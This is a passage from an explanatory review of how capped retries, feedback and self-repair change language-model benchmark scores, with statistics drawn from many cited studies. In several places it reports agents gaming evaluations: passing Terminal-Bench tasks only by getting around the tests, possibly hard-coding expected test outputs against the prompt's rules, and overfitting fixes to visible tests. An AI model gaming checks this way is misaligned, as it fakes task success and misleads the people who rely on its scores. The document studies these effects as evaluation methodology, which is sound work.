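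In the simulation with evenly spread p, this rule reduced the typical error from about 0.4 to 0.2 points. It helps most when a benchmark has many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. If most tasks are hard, few drop out early, so the rule distributes attempts almost evenly. The team says it could not clearly separate this rule's benefit from that of the better fit on real data.

Until every task has a pass, this rule is the same as what Meir's group calls Reset-and-Discard. The model attempts every unsolved task once per round, and solved tasks drop out. Meir's group uses the rounds to estimate the power-law exponent directly. If p follows a beta distribution, the number of unsolved tasks divided by the number solved in the next round rises by 1/α each round. If p is spread evenly, for example, the ratio is 2 at the start, 3 after one round and 4 after two, so α is 1.

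For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the first 15 rounds gave an exponent of 0.34, the same as the team found from pass@k at large k. The method didn't work for the two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, because they solved almost every problem within a few rounds and left too few unsolved problems to measure.

### Impossible or merely very hard?

None of these methods can distinguish a very small p from p = 0 on an unsolved task. This matters because pass@k levels off at 1 minus the share of tasks with p = 0, as Bay and Yearick show. If 10% of tasks are impossible for a model, its score can never exceed 90%. If those tasks instead have p = 0.000001, the score will eventually approach 100%. After 10,000 attempts at such a task, the chance of seeing no pass is still 99%, so the scores in the two cases would be almost identical. After 10 million, they would differ by almost 10 points.

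With fewer attempts, even moderately hard tasks can look impossible. Suvarna's group reports that Qwen3.5-9B passed one Terminal-Bench task once in 32 attempts and another not at all. This is weak evidence that the second task is harder, because a task with a 1 in 32 chance of passing on each attempt has a 36% chance of producing no passes in 32 attempts. The second task's chance of passing per attempt could be as high as 9% at the 95% confidence level. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) likewise warns that, in its own data, the share still unsolved after 32 attempts doesn't show where the curve will level off.

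Whether a fitted curve approaches 100% or levels off below it depends on what the model assumes about impossible tasks, those whose chance of being solved on any one attempt, p, is 0. The beta distribution gives no weight to p = 0, so its predictions always rise toward 100%. Kazdan's team also tried a model with a separate group of tasks at p = 0, whose predictions level off below 100%. In a simulation where half the tasks had p = 0.3 and half were impossible, their standard fit overestimated pass@1000 when every task got the same number of attempts, because it treated some of the impossible tasks as merely hard. Giving the unsolved tasks more attempts reduced the error by making a moderately small p less plausible. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row rule out values of p above about 3/n, but not smaller ones.

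Brown's group observes that a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. So p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is almost never exactly 0 unless settings such as top-k and top-p exclude tokens a solution needs. But an evaluator can't tell from this whether 1,000 attempts, or a billion, would be enough. The eight Pythia models the group tested on CodeContests solved no problems in 10,000 attempts each, which could mean that p is tiny or that it is 0.

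Checking a benchmark's answers and tests can sometimes explain why a model fails a problem. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 grade-school math problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, and Brown's team found that the benchmark's official answer to the remaining problem was wrong. They also ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one of these solutions failed.

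Another model's success can show that a task isn't broken. GLM-5.2 passed 26 of its 32 attempts at the task that Qwen3.5-9B failed 32 times, so the tests do accept some solutions. Qwen3.5-9B's p on that task could still be anywhere from 0 to about 9%.

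## Do capped retries hide task difficulty or reveal it?

In a capped retry protocol, the evaluator checks each attempt at a task and lets the agent retry until it succeeds or reaches the cap of K attempts. Before each new attempt, the evaluator restores the original prompt and files, so the agent learns nothing from its earlier failures. Passing error messages to the next attempt would make it a different protocol.

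On the two-group benchmark, retrying each task until it succeeds or reaches ten attempts takes about 1,906 attempts in total on average, while giving all 500 tasks ten attempts each takes 5,000. Both methods solve the same expected share of tasks, 82.6%, which is the benchmark's pass@10. However, stopping at the first success leaves it unknown whether the agent could have solved the task a second time.

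Capped retries can hide or reveal task difficulty, depending on what the evaluator records. Recording only whether each task was solved hides most of the differences between tasks. If the evaluator also records the attempt on which the agent first solved each task, the results reveal a good deal about the benchmark as a whole, though not much about any single task.

### What a solved-or-unsolved mark leaves out

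*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a paper on predicting whether a model will succeed, points out that difficulty depends on what counts as success, so a task that is hard to solve in one attempt may be much easier in several. The table shows how much the retry cap affects the agent's chance of solving a task.

| Success probability (p) | Cap of 1 | Cap of 4 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
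| 0.99 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 34% | 65% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a cap of ten, the mark barely distinguishes a task with p = 0.5 from one with p = 0.99, although the difference matters a lot to a user who gets one attempt. It is equally poor at distinguishing p = 0.001 from p = 0.

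An agent that solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt has an even chance of solving it within K attempts when (1 − p)^K = 1/2. Unless K is very small, this happens at about p = (ln 2)/K, or 0.69/K. The exact value is 0.067 for a cap of 10 and 0.0069 for a cap of 100. A pass or fail mostly shows whether a task's p is above or below this value. Raising the cap from 10 to 100 makes tasks with p = 0.01 easier to tell from impossible ones, but makes tasks with p = 0.1 look the same as tasks with p = 0.99.

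Two agents can therefore get the same score and differ greatly in reliability. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, versions of Grok and Sol each solved 20 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts. Scoring each task as solved or unsolved within eight attempts would give both 80%. But Sol passed all eight attempts on eight tasks, while Grok did so on only one. Sol's pass^2 was 44% and Grok's was 16%.

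Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made a related complaint about comparisons between agents. They retried a model up to five times on HumanEval whenever its program failed the problem's example tests, gradually raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5. This simple method was about as accurate as the best published agent they tested, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much. They call retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to raise accuracy. That is fair if the comparison is meant to test a new agent design and ignores the number of attempts, but a programmer who has good tests still gets more working programs from retrying.

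A task may also go unsolved because the task or the system running it is faulty, which a higher cap can't fix. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) audited 639 tasks from the development of Terminal-Bench 3, including 125 that no agent had honestly passed. Of those 125, the task author's reference solution failed on 14, breakdowns in the computing system dominated the results on another 8, agents could pass another 4 only by getting around the tests, and 21 more had too little evidence that a working solution existed.

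That left 78 candidates for tasks that are solvable but too hard for the agents tested. This label is provisional because the reference solution had run only once for 53 of them. On one of the 78, iron-codex, the agents failed all 33 attempts, and a typical failed attempt used about 275,000 output tokens. On another of the 125 tasks, pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts broke down before the agent had done any substantive work. Both tasks have a pass rate of 0%, but only the iron-codex failures are evidence of what the agents can do.

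### What the number of the successful attempt adds

Suppose the evaluator records which attempt first solved each task. The table shows the expected results on the two-group benchmark, where half the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1.

| Attempt | Tasks still unsolved | Easy tasks among them | Solved on this attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| 2 | 250 | 25 | 45 | 18% |
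| 3 | 205 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 11% |
| 4 | 182.5 | 0.25 | 18.5 | 10% |

Each task's p stays the same on every attempt. The success rate falls because the agent solves most of the easy tasks on its first attempt, so mostly hard ones remain. If every task had p = 0.5, the rate would stay at 50%, and the second attempt would solve about 125 of the 250 remaining tasks rather than 45. Retrying the failed tasks once distinguishes the two benchmarks, even though they have the same pass@1.

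Huang, in *The Retry Tax*, gives an exact identity for the fall. Let m be the average p among the tasks still unsolved and V the variance of p among them. The success rate on the following attempt is then

next m = m − V/(1 − m)

A task with success rate p remains unsolved after one more attempt with probability 1 − p, so the average success rate among the remaining tasks is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p. If p has mean m and variance V, these averages are m − m² − V and 1 − m, and their ratio is m − V/(1 − m). On the two-group benchmark, m starts at 0.5 and V at 0.16, so the success rate on the second attempt is 0.5 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.18. Among the 250 tasks left, V is 0.0576, so the success rate on the third attempt is 0.18 − 0.0576/0.82 ≈ 0.11.

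An evaluator can also use the identity in reverse to estimate how much p varies between tasks from the first two success rates alone. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks, is 1 minus the second rate divided by the first. For the two-group benchmark this is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64, which matches the direct calculation.

All this assumes that each task's p stays the same across attempts and that attempts at a task are independent. A record of capped retries can't confirm either assumption. If 500 identical tasks had a p that dropped from 50% to 18% to 11% because the evaluator failed to reset something properly, the expected record would match the table's success rates exactly. Ruling this out requires continuing attempts after the first success.

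### What one success says about one task

The attempt number is much weaker evidence about a single task. On the two-group benchmark, a task has a 90% chance of being easy if the agent first solves it on the first attempt, 50% if on the second, and 10% if on the third. The 50% is the same as before the agent tried, so a first success on the second attempt doesn't help identify the task's group. An evaluator who didn't know the two groups in advance would learn even less, because a first success on the third attempt is compatible with any per-attempt success rate from about 0.8% to 84% at the 95% confidence level.

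Meir and colleagues suggest judging a problem's difficulty by the round in which a model first solves it. In their view, problems that take several rounds are the ones the model gets right only some of the time, and those are the most useful for further training. This should work for choosing a large batch of training problems, where a few mistakes don't matter, but not for proving that a particular problem is hard.

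They also use the falling success rate to choose which task to try next. A task that the agent has failed several times is probably hard, so a new task is more likely to be solved. They simulated two ways of allocating attempts, using recorded attempts by a DeepSeek agent at 266 SWE-bench Lite issues. Giving each unsolved issue one attempt per round took 182 attempts to solve 10% of the issues. Staying with each issue until the agent solved it, or until its 250 recorded attempts ran out, took 6,448. The second method takes so many more attempts because a nearly impossible issue can use up all 250 and still be unsolved.

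Token counts can also help indicate difficulty. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues looked at the minimum number of output tokens needed to pass each Terminal-Bench task that at least one agent had passed. When a task from their broader group of genuinely hard candidates is paired with a tractable one, this measure ranks the hard candidate higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Recorded attempts by a coding agent

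Huang tested the idea on existing data by replaying recorded attempts. For a cap of two and a task with recorded attempts A, B and C, the replay takes every ordered pair, counts the second attempt only if the first failed, and averages the results. This gives the same share of solved tasks as Chen's counting formula. Because the replay weights every order equally, the success rate can't fall across retries just because changes in the agent or its servers made later recorded attempts worse.

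The main example is the OpenHands agent running GPT-5, with four recorded attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. The records come from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026). This is Zhemin Huang, not Wei-Jung Huang, who wrote *The Retry Tax*. The success rates in the third column follow from the shares of solved tasks.

| Cap | Tasks solved | Success rate among remaining tasks | Cost per completed task | Cost per added completion |
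|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 59.7% | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 16% | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 7% | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 5% | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The first attempt solved 59.7% of the tasks, but a second attempt solved only about 16% of the rest, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.73. Most of this agent's failures were on tasks it would probably fail again, so bad luck explains few of them.

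These figures measure how hard a task is for this particular agent, and people may judge its difficulty quite differently. Bai and colleagues compared developers' estimates of how long each task would take with the number of tokens agents used on it, averaged over eight models. The two rankings agreed only modestly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no association. About 7% of the tasks that developers expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

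### Why later completions cost more

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares language models by the expected cost of a success, which for a single task is the cost of one attempt divided by p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. At $1 per attempt, the expected cost is $10 when p = 0.1 and infinite when p = 0. When every task has the same p, a cap on retries doesn't change this ratio because it reduces attempts and successes in the same proportion.

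Huang proves that the ratio changes when p differs between tasks. Any cap of two or more then raises the average cost per completion compared with a single attempt, provided every attempt costs the same and the assumptions above hold. Huang calls this increase the retry tax. On the two-group benchmark, an agent with one attempt per task needs two attempts per completion. With a cap of two, it makes 1.5 attempts per task on average and solves 59% of the tasks, which comes to 2.54 attempts per completion. If every task had p = 0.5, the same 1.5 attempts would solve 75% of the tasks, and the agent would still need two attempts per completion.

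With a cap of two attempts, the average number of attempts per solved task is exactly 1 + V/pass@2 times what it is with one attempt per task, where V is the variance across tasks of p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Here that is 1 + 0.16/0.59 = 1.27. The increase comes from the hard tasks, which use more attempts and produce fewer successes.

The average number of attempts needed for each added completion is 1 divided by the success rate among the tasks still unsolved. Under Huang's assumptions that rate can't rise with further retries, so the number of attempts can't fall. On the two-group benchmark it goes from 2 to 5.6, 9.1 and 9.9, and it approaches 10 as the last easy tasks are solved. It therefore directly measures how hard the remaining tasks are.

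The average cost per completed task hides how expensive later attempts are. With a cap of four attempts, the OpenHands agent's average was $1.32, but each completion added by the fourth attempt cost $10.14. Just under 5% of fourth attempts succeeded, so it took about 21 of them, at $0.48 each, to complete one more task. Someone who values a completed task at $5 should stop after two attempts, because the second costs $3.02 per added completion and the third costs $6.96.

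The $10.14 is a rough figure. It depends on the 30 tasks that the agent solved exactly once in four attempts, and with so few tasks, chance alone could easily move it by $2.

The cost per completion rises both because retries succeed less often and because they cost more on average. The OpenHands agent's first attempts cost $0.42 on average, and its attempts at the remaining tasks cost about $0.48. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that agents were less accurate on problems that used more tokens. The cost per completion was 1.90 times as high with a cap of four attempts as with one attempt. It would have been about 1.75 times as high if all attempts had cost the same, so the selection of harder tasks accounts for most of the increase.

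Huang repeated the comparison on two other sets of records. One covers the 12 configurations that Bjarnason's group ran ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, with every attempt counted as one unit of cost. The other covers four configurations on 164 airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer service benchmark τ-bench.

| Records | Configurations | Cost per completion with a cap of four, relative to one attempt | 95% interval |
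|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason's group, SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 1.77 | 1.71 to 1.85 |
| τ²-bench | 4 | 1.24 | 1.15 to 1.33 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 1.90 | 1.79 to 2.02 |

The first two ratios are medians over the configurations. Two of the three sets use the same 500 tasks, so the three sets are not three independent confirmations.

The ratio also depends on how often the agent succeeds on its first attempt, so the lower ratio doesn't show that τ²-bench tasks are more alike in difficulty. Suppose an agent always passes a share m of the tasks and never passes the others. If all attempts cost the same, a cap of four attempts multiplies the cost per completion by m + 4(1 − m), the highest ratio possible for any mix of tasks with the same first-attempt success rate. This limit is 2.2 for an agent that starts at 60% but only 1.3 for one that starts at 90%. A strong agent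 therefore has a low ratio even if the few tasks it fails are impossible for it.

Huang's results also depend on making the attempts one after another and paying for each in full. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives a hypothetical example where extra attempts reduce the cost. Each attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding for $1, a 10% chance of succeeding for $100 and a 10% chance of failing for $100. Making one attempt at a time costs about $23 per success, counting failures, whatever the retry cap. Running two attempts in parallel and cancelling the other as soon as one succeeds lowers this to about $10, because one usually succeeds for $1 before the other becomes expensive.

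### The bias from stopping at success

Capped retries also make it easy to overestimate p. The obvious estimate divides a task's successes by its attempts, so a task solved on the third attempt gets 1/3. On average, this estimate is correct when the number of attempts is fixed in advance, but too high when the attempts stop at the first success.

Suppose p = 0.1 and there is no cap. One time in ten the first attempt passes, and the estimate is 100%. With ten fixed attempts, that lucky start would usually be followed by many failures that bring the estimate back down. Stopping at success prevents those failures from ever happening. The average of the estimate is

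−p × ln(p)/(1 − p)

which is 0.26 for p = 0.1, more than two and a half times too high. For p = 0.5 it is 0.69. A cap reduces the bias only slightly unless it is very low. For p = 0.1 the average is still 0.24 with a cap of ten and 0.19 with a cap of four.

Dividing total successes by total attempts avoids this problem if the tasks are equally hard. With 250 tasks at p = 0.1 and a cap of ten attempts, the expected totals are about 163 successes in 1,628 attempts, which gives the correct rate of 0.1. But on a mixed benchmark this pooled rate is too low, because the hard tasks contribute most of the attempts.

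| Estimate on the two-group benchmark, cap of ten | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved on the first attempt | 50% |
| Average of each task's successes divided by attempts | 59% |
| All successes divided by all attempts | 22% |

Only the first of these matches the true average of 50%. The pooled rate is still useful for accounting, since dividing 1 by it gives the number of attempts per completion. With a cap of four, the pooled rate for the OpenHands agent would be about 34%, far below the 59.7% of tasks that the agent solved in one attempt.

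Only the first attempt gives an unbiased estimate of a single task's p. An estimate that assigns a number to each possible outcome is right on average for every p only if it assigns 1 when the first attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. Using the later attempts requires combining information from several tasks.

The share of tasks solved by attempt k is a valid estimate of pass@k for any k up to the cap, however p is distributed. It is noisier than Chen's estimate from a full set of K attempts per task, because the evaluator can't reshuffle attempts that were never run. The success rate at each attempt among the tasks still unsolved is also valid for any distribution of p. But pass^k can't be calculated for k above 1, because retries stop at a task's first success.

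*CUA-SWE* avoids this loss by making all three attempts regardless of the results. For two of its domains, it reports both the cumulative score and the share of tasks with zero, one, two or three successes. Readers can work out a capped protocol's results from complete records like these, but not the reverse.

### Treating the cap as censoring

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that its value lies beyond a limit. A task that fails ten times under a cap of ten is censored, because its first success would have come on a later attempt, or never. Leaving such tasks out makes the agent look better than it is. If each attempt has a 0.1 probability of success and the cap is ten, dividing successes by attempts on the solved tasks alone gives about 0.22.

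The remedy is to include each task in the likelihood with the probability of its observed outcome. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a first success on attempt n has probability p(1 − p)^(n − 1), and K failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^K. An evaluator can then fit a model of how p varies between tasks to the solved and unsolved tasks together. The beta-binomial method of Kazdan and colleagues does this without modification. Stopping at the first success, like their rule for choosing the next task, depends only on past results, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't depend on the distribution of p, and the best fit stays the same. The method doesn't cover agents that learn from their earlier failures.

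The fit is only as good as the assumed distribution. For a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the success rate on attempt r among the tasks still unsolved is α/(α + β + r − 1). If α and β are chosen to match the OpenHands agent's first two rates, 59.7% and 16%, the formula predicts 9.2% and 6.4% for the next two, but the recorded rates were 7.1% and 4.8%. The differences are small enough that chance could explain part of them, but they suggest that this benchmark has more nearly impossible tasks than the fitted distribution predicts. Tasks with faulty tests could be one reason.

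Censoring can also happen inside an attempt. Most evaluators limit the number of tokens an agent may use, and an attempt that hits the limit may end without an answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats such attempts as censored and keeps them separate from completed wrong answers. Counting them as failures is correct for pass@k under a fixed token limit, because the limit is part of the set-up that defines p. But ten unfinished attempts are weaker evidence than ten wrong answers that the agent can't do the task, because it may only need more tokens per attempt, which extra retries don't provide.

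## Are retries with feedback a different test from independent retries?

Feedback makes retrying a different test, because it changes the success probability p from one attempt to the next. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k needs one p for all k attempts. Suppose instead that h_t is the chance that attempt t passes when every earlier attempt has failed. Then

chance of solving the task within K attempts = 1 − (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_K)

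With independent attempts, every h equals p and this becomes the ordinary pass@k formula. If p = 0.1, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 19% of the time. If an error message raises the second attempt's chance of success to 0.6, the figure rises to 64%. If a misleading message lowers that chance to 0.02, the figure drops to 12%.

Chen's counting formula fails for the same reason. It averages over every group of k attempts, which makes sense only if the attempts are interchangeable, and a fifth attempt made with feedback from four failures isn't interchangeable with a first one. Five linked attempts produce a single yes or no for "solved within five", so the evaluator must repeat the whole sequence to get a more precise score.

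The results can show that p has changed, because independent retries normally succeed less often as the easier tasks are solved. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at short Python problems, showing each model its last program and the error message. On 257 MBPP problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 164 on the first attempt (64%) and 59 of the remaining 93 on the second (63%). Independent retries would keep the success rate this steady only if every problem had about the same p. Arimbur ran the models at temperature 0, where a model mostly repeats its answer to an unchanged prompt, so nearly all the gain probably came from the changed prompt.

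### Kinds of feedback

| Feedback | What the next attempt usually sees |
|---|---|
| None | The original task only |
| Pass/fail only | The task, the earlier attempts and a notice that they failed |
| Test output | The same, plus error messages or failed tests |
| Written critique | The same, plus an explanation of the failure by a person or a model |

In every row except the first, the model sees both its own failed program and a message about it. Some experiments separate the effects of the two by leaving out the program or making the message uninformative.

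### Seq@K

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) score a model by the share of tasks it solves within K attempts, with feedback after each failure. By default, the model receives the task and all its earlier attempts with their feedback before each new attempt. The researchers tested 16 models on 7 benchmarks, mostly with up to five attempts, but did not test all 16 on any one benchmark.

Only four models were tested on the two coding benchmarks, HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, where each task requires writing a simple function and then a harder one that builds on it. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with five attempts, averaged over three runs at temperature 0.7.

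| Model | HumanEval Pro: pass@5 | HumanEval Pro: pass/fail feedback | HumanEval Pro: failed-test details | MBPP Pro: pass@5 | MBPP Pro: pass/fail feedback | MBPP Pro: failed-test details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 |
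| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 |

On HumanEval Pro, the gap between the best and worst model grew from 10.8 points under pass@5 to 51.7 points when models retried with details of failed tests. Gemini 3 Flash moved from last place to second. The gap also grew on MBPP Pro, from 18.5 to 31.1 points, but that change is within the margin of error.

Models differ partly in whether they change their answer at all. Across the two coding benchmarks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts and 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's were exact copies of the previous attempt. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same program.

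On AdvancedIF, which tests whether models follow complicated instructions, feedback instead narrowed the gap between the best and worst of seven models from 33.3 points to 6.7. With feedback, all seven scored between 93% and 100% on 30 tasks, so the remaining gap is two tasks. The models may still differ in how well they use feedback, but the benchmark became too easy to show it.

Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, none of which involved coding, the rank correlation between pass@5 and the score with feedback was 0.68. Much of that may come from pooling five benchmarks, since every model did well on AdvancedIF and badly on some of the others. When Yen and colleagues compared only the gains from attempts two to five, the correlation was −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.31. They conclude that the two scores measure different abilities. The data are consistent with that conclusion but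 can't rule out a moderate correlation, especially as 11 of the 26 pairs gained nothing from independent retries.

To compare scores as guides for choosing a model, the researchers simulated a developer who tries the four coding models on ten tasks, picks the best and then uses it with test feedback on new tasks. On HumanEval Pro, a developer who chose by pass@5 got a model that solved 70.8% of the new tasks on average. Choosing by results after three attempts with feedback raised this to 96.8%, at about four-fifths of the cost. On MBPP Pro the figures were 90.2% and 98.4%. These results strongly support testing models the way they will be used, but they don't show that pass@5 is a bad guide for someone who plans to use independent retries. The comparisons of coding scores, rankings and model choice also use only 28 to 45 tasks per benchmark.

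### When feedback gives away the answer

The feedback in those coding experiments included up to two failed tests, each with the function call, the expected output and the program's actual output. The next attempt was then graded on the same tests. A model could therefore pass partly by writing the expected outputs into its program, although the prompt prohibited this.

Feedback can also supply information that the task should have included. In one HumanEval Pro task, the tests call a function named any_account_below_zero, a name that is not in the prompt. Sonnet 4.6 got the name from the test output, renamed its function and passed without changing the logic. Qwen3 Coder Flash was given the same output and failed five times. Yen and colleagues found 15 such tasks among 100 and left them out of the coding scores above. They checked only function names, so other gaps in the descriptions may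 remain.

Sonnet's rise from 35.8% to 97.5% could thus reflect good debugging, feedback that supplied information missing from the prompts, or both. Its 61.7% with pass/fail feedback shows that some of the gain required no test details. Even a bare "failed" lets the model rule out its preferred reading of the task, which five independent attempts may all follow.

Written critiques raise the same problem. On CLBench DKR, a test of reasoning from supplied domain knowledge, critics who had seen the grading criteria helped models fix 73.8% of the requirements they had initially failed. Critics who hadn't seen the criteria helped them fix 36.8%, about the same as independent retries (36.5%). The critiques apparently helped because the critics knew how the work would be graded. Feedback like this is realistic when a user knows what they want and can explain it, but not when the agent works alone.

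A safer design uses separate tests for feedback and for grading. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) showed models their failures on one set of tests and ran a hidden set once, after the last revision. The hidden tests covered different kinds of behavior or attack, so memorizing the visible cases would not be enough to pass. The paper compared two kinds of feedback on the same first programs. Structured feedback turned 80 failures into passes and broke no working programs, while raw test logs fixed 83 and broke 3. Some programs still passed every visible test and failed the hidden ones.

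Overfitting to the feedback tests can be severe on repository tasks. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) describes 220 cases in which a model's fix failed model-generated tests. Revising the code against those tests produced 22 fixes that passed them, but 14 of the 22 failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Overfitting remained common when the model saw only a pass/fail flag.

### Self-repair against fresh attempts

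In self-repair, a model tries to correct its own failed program. Retrying raises the score even without feedback, so an informative test compares self-repair with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared retries with feedback to independent retries, using models that are now outdated. On APPS problems, GPT-4 wrote several initial programs, then explained and repaired the failures. Ten initial programs with one repair each gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh ones. Varied starting programs mattered more than many repairs of the same program. GPT-4's explanations were also a weak point, since the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6% when human programmers wrote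 the explanations instead.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) added a placebo, which was a notice with no detail beyond the fact that the program was wrong. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of small open-weight models, attempted 378 Python problems, with up to eight retries on each problem they failed. The table shows the percentage of the 378 problems solved by the end of the retries.

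| What each retry saw | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and placebo | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Failed program, test output and a request to diagnose the error | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Fresh attempts added 18.3 points to the smallest model's first-attempt score of 56.6%, while retries with test output added 12.2. Test output therefore seems to help this model only when the comparison is with no retries. Verma attributes the gap to anchoring, in which a model shown its failed program tends to make small edits to it. Between 33% and 68% of such retries were nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The test output came from the same tests that graded the programs, so any leakage would have favored the methods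 that used it, which still scored lower.

Showing a failed program hurt the weakest model most and the 7-billion-parameter model hardly at all, so these results are weak evidence about much stronger models. With pass/fail feedback, Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher than with the same number of independent attempts. But more capable models don't always gain. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that independent attempts consistently beat sequential ones on LiveCodeBench, both for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for two smaller DeepSeek models.

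Even when feedback beats fresh attempts, the model may not be learning from its particular mistake. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested this with programs that control a simulated robot arm. They allowed up to five retries for each of 252 failed programs, resetting the scene every time and leaving the failed program out of the prompt. Fresh attempts solved 68.3% of the cases, and attempts with short instructions matched to the type of failure solved 85.3%. But attempts with instructions for a different type of failure solved 86.1%, as did attempts with one fixed set of instructions per task. The benefit seems to have come from general advice about the task, which the model could have had from the start. In a separate test, including that advice and the retry wording in the first prompt raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%.

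Bad advice can also make retries worse than fresh attempts. On a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, the standard instruction to grip objects at the center reduced recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

### VRL-Bench: what an agent carries between attempts

Agents need more detailed rules than single-function code generation, because they can change their surroundings as well as their text. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, set out such rules for agents that operate web pages. (This is a different team from the Bai and colleagues who recorded the OpenHands attempts.)

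An attempt runs from a reset to success, failure or a limit on the number of actions, and each agent gets at most six attempts. It can't return to an intermediate point and try another route. All methods share the first attempt, so they start from the same recorded failure. Between attempts, an agent may keep text derived from its earlier failures at that task, but its memory is cleared before the next task. An attempt in which the agent fails to take any action still counts toward the six but adds nothing to memory.

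*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) uses a different reset rule when collecting experience for training. It leaves the agent's code edits in place after a failure, so the next attempt starts from a partly changed repository. Success on the third attempt is then closer to completing one task over three sessions.

The control in VRL-Bench is an agent that retries with no memory. The researchers compared it with three existing methods. Reflexion writes a note about each failure, DC-Cu keeps rewriting a cheat sheet, and ACE adds entries to a playbook. DC-Cu and ACE normally carry lessons between tasks, so the researchers adapted them to learn within a single task. They also designed a fourth method, VEX², in which a language model lists possible strategies and divides the remaining attempts among them. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts on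 MiniWoB (640 small web exercises) and WebShop (100 shopping requests).

| Method | MiniWoB: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniWoB: GPT-5.4 nano | MiniWoB: GLM-4.7-FlashX | WebShop: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WebShop: GPT-5.4 nano | WebShop: GLM-4.7-FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without memory | 87.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| Reflexion | 88.9 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| DC-Cu | 85.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 46 | 45 | 39 |
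| ACE | 89.4 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 59 | 50 | 45 |
| VEX² | 93.9 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 61 | 56 | 58 |

Each existing method scored higher than plain retrying in some columns and lower in others. Of the 18 comparisons, six had 95% intervals that excluded zero, four of them gains and two losses. The other 12 differences could be due to chance. VEX² scored higher than plain retrying in all six columns, and clearly higher in four. However, it makes an extra model call after each failure, and the benchmark gives methods equal numbers of attempts, not equal numbers of tokens.

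Bai, Miao and colleagues also tested five schedules that varied how often an agent saw its notes. On 134 household tasks in AlfWorld, a text-based simulation, an agent that always saw them solved 76.1%, one that never did solved 74.6%, and one that saw them three-quarters of the time solved 81.3%. These scores are too close to rank. The researchers emphasize that different schedules solved different tasks after an initial failure. The best schedule solved 33 of the 58 tasks that initially failed, while all five together solved 49. However, five schedules also allow five times as many retries as one, and independent retries would also solve different tasks by chance.

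### What a comparison must hold fixed

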